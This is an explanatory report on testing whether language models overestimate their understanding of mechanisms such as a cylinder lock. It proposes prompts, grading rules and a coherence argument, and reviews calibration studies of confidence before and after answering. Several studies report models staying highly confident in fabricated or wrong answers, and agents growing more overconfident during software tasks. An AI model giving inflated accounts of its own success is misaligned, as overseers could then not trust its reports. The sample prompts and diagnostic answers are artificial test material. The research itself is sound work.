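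Ratings of effort and ability generally predicted mistakes at least as well as confidence did. Models tended to report more effort on tasks they got wrong. Choosing the best of the seven ratings for each model improved on confidence alone by an average of 7 to 10 percentage points of AUROC, depending on the type of model and the difficulty of the tasks. This overstates the practical benefit, because the researchers chose the best rating after seeing the results, and the best of the seven can never do worse than confidence. But effort also added information when the researchers combined it with confidence in a statistical model. Ratings of pleasantness, goals and self-esteem added very little.

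The question about understanding asks whether the model understood the *problem*, such as what a chemistry question was asking, rather than how something works. It therefore differs from the human test, although it sounds the closest to it. On hard tasks, this rating was a poor guide to success. The table shows calibration error (lower is better) followed by resolution (higher is better) for four of the models.

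| Model | Understanding of the problem | Confidence | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 mini | 0.278 / 0.008 | 0.150 / 0.043 | 0.088 / 0.070 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.083 / 0.040 | 0.046 / 0.045 | 0.013 / 0.054 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.176 / 0.034 | 0.120 / 0.044 | 0.027 / 0.058 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 0.119 / 0.009 | 0.117 / 0.012 | 0.010 / 0.052 |

This is not surprising, since a model can understand a hard question well and still be unable to answer it. The calibration figures are also somewhat artificial. The researchers calculated them by rescaling each rating to run from 0 to 1 and treating it as a probability of success, but a 9 out of 10 for understanding a question is not a forecast of being right 90% of the time. The resolution figures do not have this problem, and effort still does better on them for these models.

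As with P(IK), the effort ratings might mostly reflect how hard the tasks are for anyone. On the standard tasks, the ratings improved the fit of a statistical model by 0.097 in pseudo-R² when the researchers controlled only for prompt length, but by 0.008 when they controlled for a separate language-model rating of each task's difficulty. Most of the information in the effort ratings was therefore available without asking the model about itself. But larger models reported less effort on the same tasks, which task difficulty alone would not explain.

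The researchers also asked models for ratings before they attempted the tasks, and let them decline to answer. Claude was right on 28% of the hard tasks when it had to answer all of them, 35% of those it chose to answer after rating its confidence, and 39% of those it chose after rating the effort it would need. Gemini's accuracy hardly changed, because it rarely declined in a useful way. But for four of the six models in this experiment, including Claude, advance ratings of confidence ranked the tasks slightly better than advance ratings of effort. Asking about effort may work better only after the model has attempted the task.

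A researcher could use some of these methods to check a model's ratings of how well it understands mechanisms. The researcher could ask the model to rate its understanding of many devices, ask it a diagnostic question about each, and use AUROC to measure whether it gave higher ratings to the devices it answered correctly about. AUROC works with a 7-point scale because it needs only the order of the ratings. To use ECE or the Brier score, the researcher would first have to convert a rating such as 5 out of 7 into a probability.

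A drop in ratings after explaining measures neither calibration nor discrimination. If a model lowered every rating by one point, the average drop would be larger than any in the human studies described above, except those for a few individual historical events. But the order of the ratings would stay the same, and so would the AUROC, so the model would be no better at distinguishing the mechanisms it understands from those it doesn't.

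## How would the test be run on a language model?

A researcher can test a model with most of the procedure used on people. The model rates its understanding of a mechanism, explains the mechanism and rates its understanding again. It then answers diagnostic questions, reads an expert account and gives a final rating. The main difficulty is that the researcher has no correct answer to check a rating against, and so cannot tell whether a 5 or a later 4 was more accurate. If the model instead forecasts, before and after explaining, whether a grader will pass its explanation, the researcher can check both forecasts against the grader's decision.

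### Choosing the mechanisms

The outcome can depend on which devices are chosen. In *Perceptions of Explanation Completeness Help Decrease Knowledge Overestimation* (Wilson and Marsh, 2023), 51 students explained five devices, and their average rating fell from 4.23 to 3.54. For the zipper, 65% of students lowered their rating and 16% raised it. For the flush toilet, 39% lowered it and 31% raised it, and its average rating did not fall significantly.

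Familiar devices are a particular problem with models. Thousands of web pages explain how a toilet flushes, and a leading model may explain it correctly every time. Even the highest rating would then be accurate, so the test could only detect underestimates. The researcher could first run a pilot study in which the model explains 100 mechanisms, from toilets to the carry mechanism of an old mechanical calculator, several times each. The researcher could then choose some mechanisms the model nearly always explains correctly, some it nearly always gets wrong, and some in between. The model should explain these again for the main test, because some of the pilot results will have been luck.

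"Cylinder lock" is a safer name to use with a model than "lock". Wilson and Marsh shortened the name to "lock" for a later experiment to make it clearer for students, but "lock" also covers combination padlocks and hotel key cards. A model that explained one of those would fail even if it understood cylinder locks.

### Prompts for a cylinder lock

The prompts below adapt the wording psychologists have used with people. The researcher should turn off web search before starting. As a similar precaution, Wilson and Marsh discarded ratings from students who had looked up a device in the past week.

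The prompt first has to explain what the scale means, and should illustrate it with a device that is not in the test. It also has to specify that "How does this work?" is a question about the mechanism, because, as Zemla and Corral point out, it can also be a request for instructions.

> You will rate how well you understand some devices, from 1 (very vague) to 7 (very thorough). Understanding a device means being able to say how each step in its working causes the next, not just knowing how to use it. Here are explanations of a bicycle's rim brake at three levels. Level 1: You squeeze the lever and the bicycle slows down. Level 4: Squeezing the lever pulls a cable. The cable makes two pads grip the wheel, and friction slows it. Level 7: Squeezing the lever pulls a wire through a casing that cannot shorten, so the pull reaches the brake at the other end. There the wire turns two arms on their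 pivots, and each arm presses a rubber pad against the rim. Friction between pads and rim slows the wheel, and the tire's grip on the road slows the bicycle. When the rider lets go, springs push the arms apart.

The model then gives its first rating.

> How well do you understand how a key opens the cylinder lock on a front door? Reply with one number from 1 to 7 and nothing else.

If the model normally writes a reasoning trace, the researcher should turn this off for the ratings where possible. Wilson describes work by Johnson and colleagues in which people who only reflected on whether they could explain something also lowered their ratings, though less than people who wrote the explanation. A model that sketches how the lock works in its trace may therefore give a lower first rating, which would make the measured drop smaller. Hurrying people seems to matter less. Gaviria and Corredor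 gave about half their students four seconds for each first rating, along with a memory task, and this did not significantly change the drop.

The model then writes its explanation. Telling it where to begin and end helps, as when Meyers and colleagues asked people to explain how a quartz watch works from one movement of the second hand to the next.

> Explain how the key opens this lock, from the moment the key goes in until the bolt has moved. At each step, name the part that acts, what it does and what happens as a result. Give every detail you know, and try to leave no gaps.

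For the second rating, the researcher repeats the question, adding only the word "now" to make clear that it refers to the model's current understanding.

The 2023 experiment by Wilson and Marsh suggests two further questions: what percentage of a full explanation did the model give, and what percentage of what it wrote was accurate? Students' sense of completeness predicted the drop in their ratings, as in Wilson's experiments, but their sense of accuracy did not. A person who does not know what holds the lock shut may stop writing and notice the gap, whereas a model can usually fill it with a plausible step that may be false. If people lower their ratings because they notice gaps, a model's ratings might stay high even when its explanations are poor.

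The diagnostic questions must come after the second rating, since their wording gives away part of the mechanism.

> One notch in a copied key is slightly too shallow. The key goes all the way in but will not turn. What is stopping it?
>
> A locksmith replaces the upper pins with slightly shorter ones, which still block the lock when no key is in it. Will the original key still work? Why?

Finally, the model reads an expert account.

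> The key turns a metal cylinder, the plug, inside a fixed housing. A row of holes runs from the plug into the housing. Each hole holds a lower pin, an upper pin and a spring that pushes both toward the key. With no key in the lock, the upper pins lie across the boundary between plug and housing and stop the plug from turning. Each notch in the key lifts one pair of pins. The right key lifts every pair until the join between its two pins is level with the boundary. No pin then crosses the boundary, so the key can turn the plug, which moves a cam that draws back the bolt.
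>
> How well did you understand this lock before you read this account? Reply with one number from 1 to 7.

As in the original procedure, this last question is about earlier understanding, not current understanding.

The answers to the diagnostic questions also follow from the account. A shallow notch lifts its pair of pins too far, so the lower pin crosses the boundary and jams the plug. Shorter upper pins make no difference, because the height of the join depends only on the key and the lower pin.

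### Grading the explanation

One option is to count the causal links in an explanation, as Wilson and Marsh did. For example, "The user clamps down firmly on the handles" counts as one link. Two people counted separately and settled their differences by discussion. The count measures how much causal detail someone gives, but Wilson and Marsh deliberately ignored whether the links were true, so a model could score very well by describing a lock that wouldn't work.

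A better standard for models is a list of links that an explanation has to contain. For the lock, there might be five:

- the upper pins block the plug when there is no key
- the notches lift the pins
- the right key brings every join level with the boundary
- the plug can then turn
- the turning plug draws back the bolt

An explanation passes if it includes all five and contains no false claims about how the parts act on each other. The graders should not see the model's ratings, which might influence their grading.

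*Understanding Understanding* (2024) considers whether a researcher could skip the explanation and only ask questions. It concludes that establishing understanding from answers alone can take a very large number of questions. A good explanation is more efficient because it sets out a procedure that would answer many questions nobody has asked. But the paper gives an example of a language model whose convincing explanations were worthless. This is a reason to grade explanations strictly and to check the grades against a few diagnostic questions.

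### One conversation or several

The closest equivalent to the human procedure is one continuous conversation, where the model's first rating and explanation are still in its context when it gives the second rating. This shows what an ordinary user would see after asking the same questions in a chat. But several things could affect the second rating. The model might repeat its first number for consistency, lower it because being asked again suggests that the first answer was wrong, or revise it based on what it wrote in its explanation.

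The researcher can separate these causes by using a new conversation for each step. The model gives its first rating in one conversation and its explanation in another. It gives its second rating in a third, which contains the scale, the device and the explanation, but not the first rating.

| What the model can see at the second rating | What a change from the first rating measures |
|---|---|
| First rating and explanation | Everything that happened in the conversation |
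| Explanation only | The effect of having the explanation in view |
| First rating only | The effect of rating the same device twice |
| Neither | Random variation between samples |

The last row has no human equivalent, because people's ratings can stay lower after the session. Explaining can affect a model's ratings only through the text in its context, so in a fresh context without the explanation, its ratings should on average be the same as before.

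Wilson and Marsh suggest that people lower their ratings partly because they notice how hard the explaining was. A model computes its second rating from the text in its context, so difficulty that doesn't show in that text cannot affect the rating. Some chat services remove earlier reasoning traces from the context, including any false starts the model made while working out the explanation. The researcher should record whether the trace was still in the context when the model gave its second rating.

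Whichever design the researcher chooses, each conversation should cover only one device. Gaviria and Corredor had each student explain a single historical event, partly to stop one explanation from affecting the next rating. This requires recruiting many more participants in a human study, but only starting more conversations with a model. A researcher can also copy a conversation just after the first rating and have the model write ten separate explanations from there, to see how much the second rating depends on the particular explanation it wrote.

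### Turning the rating into a forecast

To make the ratings checkable, the researcher can ask about the grade instead of about understanding. Before the explanation, the prompt would be:

> You are about to explain how a key opens a cylinder lock. A grader will pass your explanation if it includes every causal link needed to get from the key going in to the bolt moving, and gets none of them wrong. What is the probability that it will pass? Reply with one number from 0 to 1.

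After the explanation, the tester describes the same grader and standard in the prompt and asks the model for the probability that "the explanation above" will pass. The prompt has to include the standard so that the model can forecast the grade, but it should leave out the list of five links, which would reveal how the lock works.

The model forecasts the same grade twice, with different information each time. The first forecast has to allow for every explanation the model might write, while the second is about the one it wrote. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction for confidence in answers.

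These forecasts are closer to verbalized confidence than to self-rated understanding. A model might understand locks well but predict that it will fail because it tends to leave out obvious steps. A thorough study would therefore also collect ratings on the 7-point scale, in separate conversations so that neither measure influences the other, and check whether the two change in the same way.

### Why the average should stay the same

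A coherent model's average second forecast should equal its first. Suppose that when a model explains the lock, it writes a complete explanation 70% of the time and a vague one 30% of the time. It judges that a complete explanation has an 80% chance of passing and a vague one 10%. Before it writes anything, its forecast should be:

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59

After writing, the model has its explanation in context, so it should answer 0.8 or 0.1, depending on which explanation it produced. It will answer 0.8 in 70% of runs and 0.1 in the other 30%, so its average forecast over many runs is still 0.59.

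The general case works the same way. Write P(pass | prompt) for the probability of passing given only the prompt, and P(pass | prompt, explanation) for the probability once the explanation is known. These are the two ratings. To find the average second rating, multiply the rating for each possible explanation by the probability that the model writes it, and add up the results:

average second rating = Σ P(explanation | prompt) × P(pass | prompt, explanation) = P(pass | prompt) = first rating

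The middle step is the law of total probability, by which the chance of an event is the average of its chances in each possible situation, weighted by how likely each situation is.

Statisticians call this the martingale property. Intuitively, if you know you will be less confident in an hour, you should be less confident now. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) defines the property for a language model's successive answers, using only answers the model generated. The explanation test is similar, because the requests are the only outside text added to the context between the two ratings.

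A model is "coherent" here only if its two ratings fit with each other and with the explanations it writes. A person could fail the second requirement without making a logical error. They might sincerely expect to write a complete explanation of a lock, write a vague one, and reasonably become less confident. The illusion of explanatory depth is this kind of mistake about oneself. With a model, the same network produces the ratings and the explanations, so it makes sense to ask whether they agree. If the ratings fall on average over many explanations, they don't agree with what the model writes.

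The rating scale is one of three details that could produce a misleading result. With scores from 1 to 7, the rule holds if the model states the average score it expects, but not if it states the most likely score. Suppose a model assigns 60% probability to a 7 and 40% to a 2. It might answer 7 beforehand. Afterwards it would answer 7 or 2, depending on how the explanation went, and these answers average 5. Its rating would fall by two points on average even though its probabilities were coherent. Grading the explanation pass or fail, and asking the model for the probability of a pass, avoids this problem.

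Averaging over different devices could also hide the problem. If ratings of 0.9 tend to fall and ratings of 0.3 tend to rise, the changes could cancel out. The rule applies separately at each level of the first rating, so *Martingale Score* (2025) measures whether a model's starting belief predicts the direction in which that belief changes. A researcher applying such a check here should average several first ratings for each device to limit regression to the mean.

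Unlike the model's own explanation, the expert account comes from the researcher. Suppose a model consistently believes that a cylinder lock works by magnets. It may predict that its explanation will involve magnets, write that explanation, and remain just as confident that it will pass. Its average rating would not change until it read the expert account. A model can therefore be coherent but badly wrong, and a rating that doesn't drop after the model explains the lock does not show that it understood the lock.

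A systematic drop also doesn't show which rating was wrong, so researchers have to grade the explanations to find out. If the average forecast falls from 0.8 to 0.6, the two averages cannot both equal the share of explanations that pass. If that share is 0.8, explaining made the forecast too low. If it is 0.6, explaining corrected the error, and if it is 0.3, both forecasts were much too high.

### Three worked cases

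Suppose three models each write ten explanations of the lock, and six from each model pass. A forecast of 0.60 would have matched each model's pass rate. Lower Brier scores mean more accurate forecasts.

| Model | First rating | Second rating | Average drop | Brier score, first | Brier score, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.75 for all ten | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.90 for the six passes, 0.15 for the four failures | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
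| C | 0.60 | 0.45 for all ten | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.26 |

Model A shows the pattern expected from the illusion of explanatory depth. Its ratings start 0.30 too high and end 0.15 too high, so they fall by half of the initial overestimate. People's ratings of devices in Körner and colleagues' third study followed much the same pattern. However, Model A gives every explanation the same second rating, so it has become less overconfident overall but no better at telling its good explanations from its bad ones.

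Model B's average rating did not change, because (6 × 0.90 + 4 × 0.15) / 10 = 0.60, but explaining was far more informative for Model B than for the others. Before writing, its ratings indicated only that each explanation would probably pass. Afterwards, it rated every passing explanation much higher than every failing one, and its AUROC rose from 0.5 to 1. A researcher who looked only at the average drop would miss this improvement and conclude that explaining had no effect. Expected calibration error would miss it too, because it rose from 0 to 0.12 as the new ratings were slightly too low for the explanations that passed and slightly too high for those that failed.

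Model C's rating drops as much as Model A's, but Model C had no illusion. Its first rating was exactly right, and explaining made the next one too low. This might happen if post-training had rewarded the model for sounding modest after long answers, or if the model responded to the repeated question as if it were a criticism. The participants in Körner and colleagues' second study may have done something similar.

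A researcher who had only the two average ratings could not tell Model A's improvement from Model C's mistake and would miss what happened with Model B. The grades are enough to distinguish A from C, but to recognize B, the researcher also has to compare the second ratings of explanations that passed with those of explanations that failed.

The example uses ten explanations to keep the arithmetic simple, but a real study would need more. If six out of ten pass, the model's long-run pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 80%, so either Model A's forecast of 0.75 or Model C's forecast of 0.45 could be correct. With ten explanations for each of 40 devices, the margin of error for the average pass rate on those devices would be at most about 5 percentage points, which is small enough to show whether a drop of 0.15 had moved the forecasts closer to the true pass rate or further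 from it.

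## Do a model's ratings fall after it has answered?

Two non-exhaustive searches, one of research preprints and one of the wider web, found no study that ran the whole human procedure on a language model. *ChatGPT and the Illusion of Explanatory Depth* (Elsayed and Verheyen, 2024) has the most promising title, but the title could describe a study of either the chatbot or its users, and the conference listing has no abstract. *Overconfidence without Understanding* reports an experiment on whether information from a chatbot enlarges the illusion in university students.

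The closest evidence comes from studies that ask a model how likely it is to answer a question correctly, let it answer, and then ask how likely its answer is to be right. These studies ask for an answer instead of an explanation, and for a probability instead of a rating of understanding. A fall in that probability is therefore not a fall in rated understanding, though the two might have similar causes.

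### Stated confidence before and after an answer

Kale (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, compared confidence estimates made before and after answering in GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, both since superseded. The test used 750 trivia questions, 500 mathematical problems from an online forum and 400 logic puzzles. The first prompt asked the model to estimate its chance of solving the problem, from 0 to 100%, without solving it. In a separate step, the model wrote out its reasoning and answered. A final prompt showed it the question and its answer and asked for the probability that the answer was correct. This prompt left out the first estimate so that the model could not repeat or revise it.

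Lower calibration error (ECE) and higher AUROC are better.

| Model and task | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, trivia | 0.195 | 0.194 | 0.567 | 0.606 |
| GPT-5.4, mathematics | 0.381 | 0.315 | 0.719 | 0.751 |
| GPT-5.4, logic | 0.483 | 0.286 | 0.679 | 0.690 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, trivia | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.656 | 0.703 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, mathematics | 0.188 | 0.108 | 0.500 | 0.791 |
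| Claude Sonnet 4.6, logic | 0.341 | 0.472 | 0.767 | 0.695 |

Both models' confidence in mathematics was better calibrated after answering than before, as was GPT-5.4's on logic puzzles. Claude's calibration became much worse on logic puzzles, and calibration on trivia hardly changed. Discrimination improved everywhere except for Claude on logic puzzles. The largest improvement was Claude's in mathematics, where its confidence was no better than guessing before it answered and fairly informative afterwards.

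ECE does not show directly whether confidence rose or fell. Both estimates concern the same answers, so the model's accuracy is the same in both columns. If a model is overconfident at every level of confidence, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, so any change in ECE is a change in average confidence. On that assumption, GPT-5.4's confidence on logic puzzles fell by about 20 percentage points, while Claude's rose by about 13. Kale also describes Claude's confidence as inflating after reasoning.

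Trivia confidence barely changed, which looks like the human contrast between facts and mechanisms. But there may be a simpler reason, since a trivia answer adds little to the context, while a worked solution adds many steps that can visibly go wrong.

Kale also had two annotators sort 200 wrong answers by the kind of mistake. Confidence was generally lower after the answer than before. For answers with fabricated content, such as invented facts or misused theorems, it fell from 0.837 to 0.758. The size of the change did not differ significantly between kinds of mistake.

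This fall resembles the human drop, but it comes only from wrong answers. A model that learns anything from seeing its answer should become less confident when the answer is wrong and more confident when it is right. Model B in the lock example did both, and its average forecast stayed the same. The fall in Kale's sample was notably small. After writing fabricated content, the models still gave it a 76% chance of being correct.

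Kale limited each response to 450 tokens, which is short for a hard mathematical problem and could have exaggerated the changes. If the limit cut off some solutions, the model would have had an obvious reason to lower its confidence on seeing them. Its first estimate would also have been too high, because the prompt did not mention the limit.

Confidence changed more on subjects where the models were less accurate. Three native speakers of Marathi, an Indian language, wrote 201 questions about local news. GPT-5.4's ECE on these fell from 0.421 before answering to 0.287 afterwards, and Claude's fell from 0.378 to 0.255. On trivia translated into Marathi, calibration stayed close to its level in English. Answering the local questions made the models' confidence more realistic overall, but that confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones poorly (AUROC was 0.58 for GPT-5.4 and 0.62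 for Claude). A test that used only obscure mechanisms might likewise find a large drop in ratings with little improvement in discrimination.

### A second study, and a conflicting figure

Kale (2027), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, made the same comparison with seven models and nine sets of questions. The models were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and five smaller open models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Although its publication year is 2027, the paper dates from July 2026, three months before the other paper.

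For the open models, calibration improved after answering in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and subject, and stayed the same in the other. ECE improved by about 0.04 on average. AUROC rose in all 15, usually by a few hundredths. Most of these differences are small compared with the variation Kale reports for each figure, but they are so consistent that chance is unlikely to explain them.

The prompts may explain some of the improvement. Before answering, the model had to think briefly about the problem's complexity, the number of steps and the ways it might fail, but afterward it only had to give a probability. Anyone adapting this design should use the same instructions both times, because Zemla and Corral found that the framing of a question can shift people's ratings as much as an explanation does.

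The July figures for GPT-5.4 and Claude do not independently confirm the October ones, because 22 of the 24 match after rounding even though the papers name different sets of questions. The two exceptions are both in logic. The July paper gives GPT-5.4's ECE before answering as 0.38 instead of 0.48, and Claude's ECE after answering as 0.27 instead of 0.47, which makes the change from 0.34 a fall rather than a rise.

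The October figure has more support. Kale discusses the rise in the text, and Claude's Brier score on the puzzles also worsened, from 0.316 to 0.456. Claude's AUROC on logic fell in both papers. But the clearest case of a model becoming more overconfident after answering depends on a number that Kale has reported in two incompatible ways, so somebody should rerun that comparison.

### What hidden-state probes reveal

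A model's stated confidence might leave out information that the network has already computed. Kale's July paper checked this with hidden-state probes, which are simple classifiers that estimate from the network's internal activations whether an answer is right. Kale recorded the five open models' activations at the end of each confidence prompt, trained the probes on questions with known results, and tested them on other questions. The table gives the average AUROC across the five models.

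| Subject | Stated, before | Stated, after | Probe, before | Probe, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Logic | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Mathematics | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.67 |

Before a model answered, the probe predicted its success slightly better than the model's own stated confidence did afterwards. The probe's predictions improved once the answer was in the context, so answering did add information.

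The probes were also much better calibrated on factual questions and logic, where their ECE was lower by 0.17 to 0.20, but in mathematics it was lower by only 0.01 to 0.06. This comparison favors the probes because they learned how often each model was right from hundreds of marked answers, while the models received no such feedback. AUROC is a fairer test because knowing the overall success rate does not help rank one question above another, though a probe can still learn which kinds of question tend to be hard.

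Kale then trained another predictor to estimate the post-answer probe's output from the activations before the answer. Its average AUROC was 0.73 for factual questions, 0.70 for logic and 0.65 for mathematics, in each case between the scores of the two probes in the table. So some of the information that seemed to come from the answer could already be predicted from the question.

On the standard account, people discover their ignorance while trying to explain. A model's rating might fall after an explanation even though its activations already contained signs, when it gave the first rating, that its explanation would fail. In that case, the model would have failed to report that information. With an open model, a researcher could test this by training probes on those activations to predict whether an explanation will pass. The probes would need training on explanations of mechanisms, because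 Kale found that predictors trained on one subject did not work reliably on another.

### A model trained to give both estimates

Finlay and colleagues trained two models, with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters, to estimate their confidence before and after an answer, which the models in Kale's studies had not been specially trained to do. Each model states its confidence, writes a reasoning trace and an answer, and then states its confidence again. Training rewarded the model for matching its first estimate to the share of 32 attempts at the same problem that succeeded, and its second to whether that answer was right.

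One of their examples looks much like a person getting stuck on a zipper. The problem says that 196 people have flu after two rounds of infection, and asks how many people each infected person infects per round. The 7-billion-parameter model began with 80% confidence. It set up the equation 1 + *x* + *x*² = 196, found no whole-number solution, tried 13 and 14 without success, and guessed 14. Its confidence then fell to 30%. (The answer is 13, because the people infected in the first round *and* the original patient all infect others in the second, so the total is (1 + *x*)².)

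The researchers trained both models on mathematics and also tested them on graduate-level science questions, trivia and a set of obscure factual questions. Across these three unfamiliar tests, the smaller model's confidence rose by an average of 5.0 percentage points when it was right and fell by 3.6 when it was wrong. The changes varied widely between tests. Its confidence fell on the science questions and rose on trivia, whether it was right or wrong.

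Finlay and colleagues report average confidence separately for right and wrong answers. Combining the two in proportion to each model's accuracy gives the overall drop. (One row does not subtract exactly because of rounding.)

| Model and test | Accuracy | Confidence before | Confidence after | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, mathematics | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.77 | −0.02 |
| 7B, science | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.09 |
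| 7B, trivia | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.71 | −0.12 |
| 7B, obscure facts | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| 30B, mathematics | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| 30B, science | 0.58 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| 30B, trivia | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| 30B, obscure facts | 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.43 |

The larger model shows the pattern expected from the illusion of explanatory depth, though in confidence rather than understanding. It began far too confident on every test, and its confidence then fell much of the way to its real accuracy. Its confidence fell even on questions it answered correctly.

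But the training may have produced this pattern. The larger model's first estimate was close to 0.9 on every test, and on the science questions it averaged 0.890 for those the model got right and 0.888 for those it got wrong. An estimate that varies so little carries almost no information about the question. Finlay and colleagues explain that the first estimate receives a weak training signal when a model learns everything at once, and can collapse to a handful of values. They therefore trained the first estimate separately at the start, for 400 steps in the smaller model but only 100 in the larger. The smaller model's confidence did not consistently rise or fall after it answered.

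The smaller model's trivia results also show why the average change is not enough. Answering made the model overconfident, moving its average confidence from slightly below its accuracy to well above it. But answering also made its estimates more informative, since the gap between its confidence in right answers and in wrong ones doubled, from 0.13 to 0.27.

### Why reasoning can seem to raise confidence

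*Multiple Choice Questions* (Fu, Conde and colleagues, 2025) found that confidence rose when models reasoned before answering, whereas Kale mostly found improvement or a fall. The researchers gave seven models, of which GPT-4o was the most capable, more than 15,000 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. One prompt asked for only the letter of the answer, and another asked the model to reason in at least three steps first. Confidence was the probability the model gave to the letter it chose.

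Every model gave its chosen letter a higher average probability after reasoning, and the increase was larger for wrong answers than for right ones. ECE worsened for five of the seven models, including Llama 3.1-8B, where it rose from 0.11 to 0.28. It fell from 0.13 to 0.11 in GPT-4o, but that model also answered more questions correctly after reasoning. On the questions where both prompts led to the same answer, ECE worsened for all seven models.

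Much of the conflict with Kale arises because, after a reasoning trace, a high probability for the chosen letter mainly shows that the letter matches the trace.

Suppose a model's reasoning leads to B in 60% of runs and to C in 40%. Asked for a letter straight away, the model gives B a probability of 0.6 and C 0.4. After reasoning, it gives almost 1 to the letter its reasoning reached. The average probability of B over many runs is still 0.6, so the model is coherent in the sense described earlier. But the probability of the chosen letter has risen from 0.6 to nearly 1.

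On an easy question, that probability might rise only from 0.95 to nearly 1. Models make more of their mistakes on hard questions, where the probability of the chosen letter has more room to rise, so the average increase will be larger for wrong answers. Both main findings could therefore appear without the model becoming more confident that its reasoning is sound.

Fu and colleagues give an example that supports this reading. A model had to pick the option that is not a symptom of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. In its reasoning trace, the model wrongly described a slow heartbeat as a symptom, then chose it anyway. The choice was correct, and its probability was about 10 percentage points higher than when the model had answered directly, even though the reasoning did not support that choice. The researchers also compare their results to Koehler's work on people who become more confident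 in a claim by explaining it. The comparison may be right, but the example with B and C shows that the results can be explained without it.

The difference in measures doesn't explain everything, because stated confidence sometimes rises too. It apparently rose for Claude on logic puzzles, and it rose for the smaller of Finlay and colleagues' models on trivia. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) cites two studies, by Cash and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues, in which many models were more overconfident after answering than before. The experiments also used different models and questions. To separate these causes, a researcher could collect both stated confidence and token probabilities for the same answers. Once the model has reasoned, P(True) would be a better token probability to use than that of the chosen letter, because it is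 the probability the model gives to "True" when asked whether its answer is correct.

More reasoning can make a model sound less sure without making its stated confidence more accurate. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models to estimate population statistics, such as the share of Americans who have smoked at least 100 cigarettes, and to give a range for each estimate that should contain the true value 95% of the time. With more reasoning effort, models gave wider ranges relative to their estimates, which implies less confidence, but the ranges did not contain the true value significantly more often. They contained it only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and effort setting. The models gave no ratings before reasoning, so this experiment cannot show a drop in ratings.

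### Confidence during longer tasks

Barkan and colleagues tracked the confidence that ten models stated while working on 499 software problems, each of which required changes to an existing program. A model could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command or a test. After every call, it estimated its chance of eventually solving the problem, and after submitting its work, it estimated the chance that it had succeeded.

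All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became substantially less overconfident. The researchers had expected the estimates to improve as the models became familiar with each problem. For four of the ten models, confidence after submission separated successes from failures significantly better than confidence after the first tool call. Models that wrote reasoning traces did no better than the others.

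A model may have good reason to become more confident during a task, for example when a test passes. Over many tasks, however, these increases should be balanced by decreases on tasks that go badly. The Sonnet models gained confidence quickly on problems they solved, but they also gained it slowly on problems they failed. As a result, their discrimination improved at first and then fell below its starting level. For several of them, discrimination recovered when they had to assess the finished work, so assessments made after an attempt may be more informative than those made during it.

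People who rate something twice may take the second question as a hint that their first rating was too high. Repeating the question does not seem to have had that effect on these models, or something else outweighed it. Their earlier estimates stayed in the context, and the instructions stressed that the researchers were evaluating the accuracy of the estimates, not success at the tasks. However, the experiment is not a clean before-and-after test, because the first estimate came after the first tool call.

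The appearance of gradual progress may also hide failure, much as a plausible but false step can hide a gap in an explanation. A model working on a program can nearly always make another edit, and each one looks like progress whether or not it brings a solution closer.

In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues tested whether failing at one task lowers a model's confidence in the next. This is the closest any of these studies comes to the human finding that explaining one device lowers people's ratings of others. A model received nine offers of short programming jobs in a row. For each, it estimated its chance of success and decided whether to accept. It earned a dollar for correct code and lost a dollar for incorrect code, and each result stayed in the context. The researchers chose the jobs so that the model could do half of them on average, and they warned it in the prompt that past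 failures were a sign of overconfidence.

Every model still predicted success more than half the time at the end. GPT-4.1's average estimate hardly changed over the nine jobs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's estimate fell only slightly, but the model became much more selective and eventually accepted about half the jobs. A model can therefore act more cautiously while its stated confidence barely changes. This is a reason to give models a choice with consequences when testing their rated understanding, such as whether to attempt an explanation when a failure loses points.

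### Predicting the change from the starting belief

*Martingale Score* tested whether a model's starting belief predicts how that belief later changes, using six models including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1. The questions asked whether future events would happen, whether opinions from an online debating forum were right, and whether a conference would accept a scientific paper. As each model reasoned, another model read its text and scored from 0 to 1 how strongly the first model seemed to believe each claim.

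The score is the slope of a line relating the change in belief to the starting belief. If the slope is 0.10, a belief that starts at 0.8 will on average rise by 0.05 more per reasoning step, or fall by 0.05 less, than one that starts at 0.3. A coherent model should have a slope of zero. With step-by-step reasoning, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, topic and instructions. It averaged 0.04 for forecasts, 0.10 for opinions and 0.09 for papers.

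Models therefore tended to move toward the side they already favored. Random error cannot easily explain this, because regression to the mean would push the slope the other way. Telling the models to think critically made almost no difference overall. When two copies of a model argued opposite sides of a forecast, none of the slopes differed significantly from zero. That fits Koriat and colleagues' finding about listing reasons on both sides, but debate did not reliably help with opinions or papers.

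In forecasting, models with higher scores also tended to make less accurate predictions. But the slope does not show whether confidence rose or fell on average, since every belief could fall while the high ones fell less. It also concerns claims about the world rather than a model's view of its own knowledge, and the task is closer to arguing for an answer than to explaining a mechanism.

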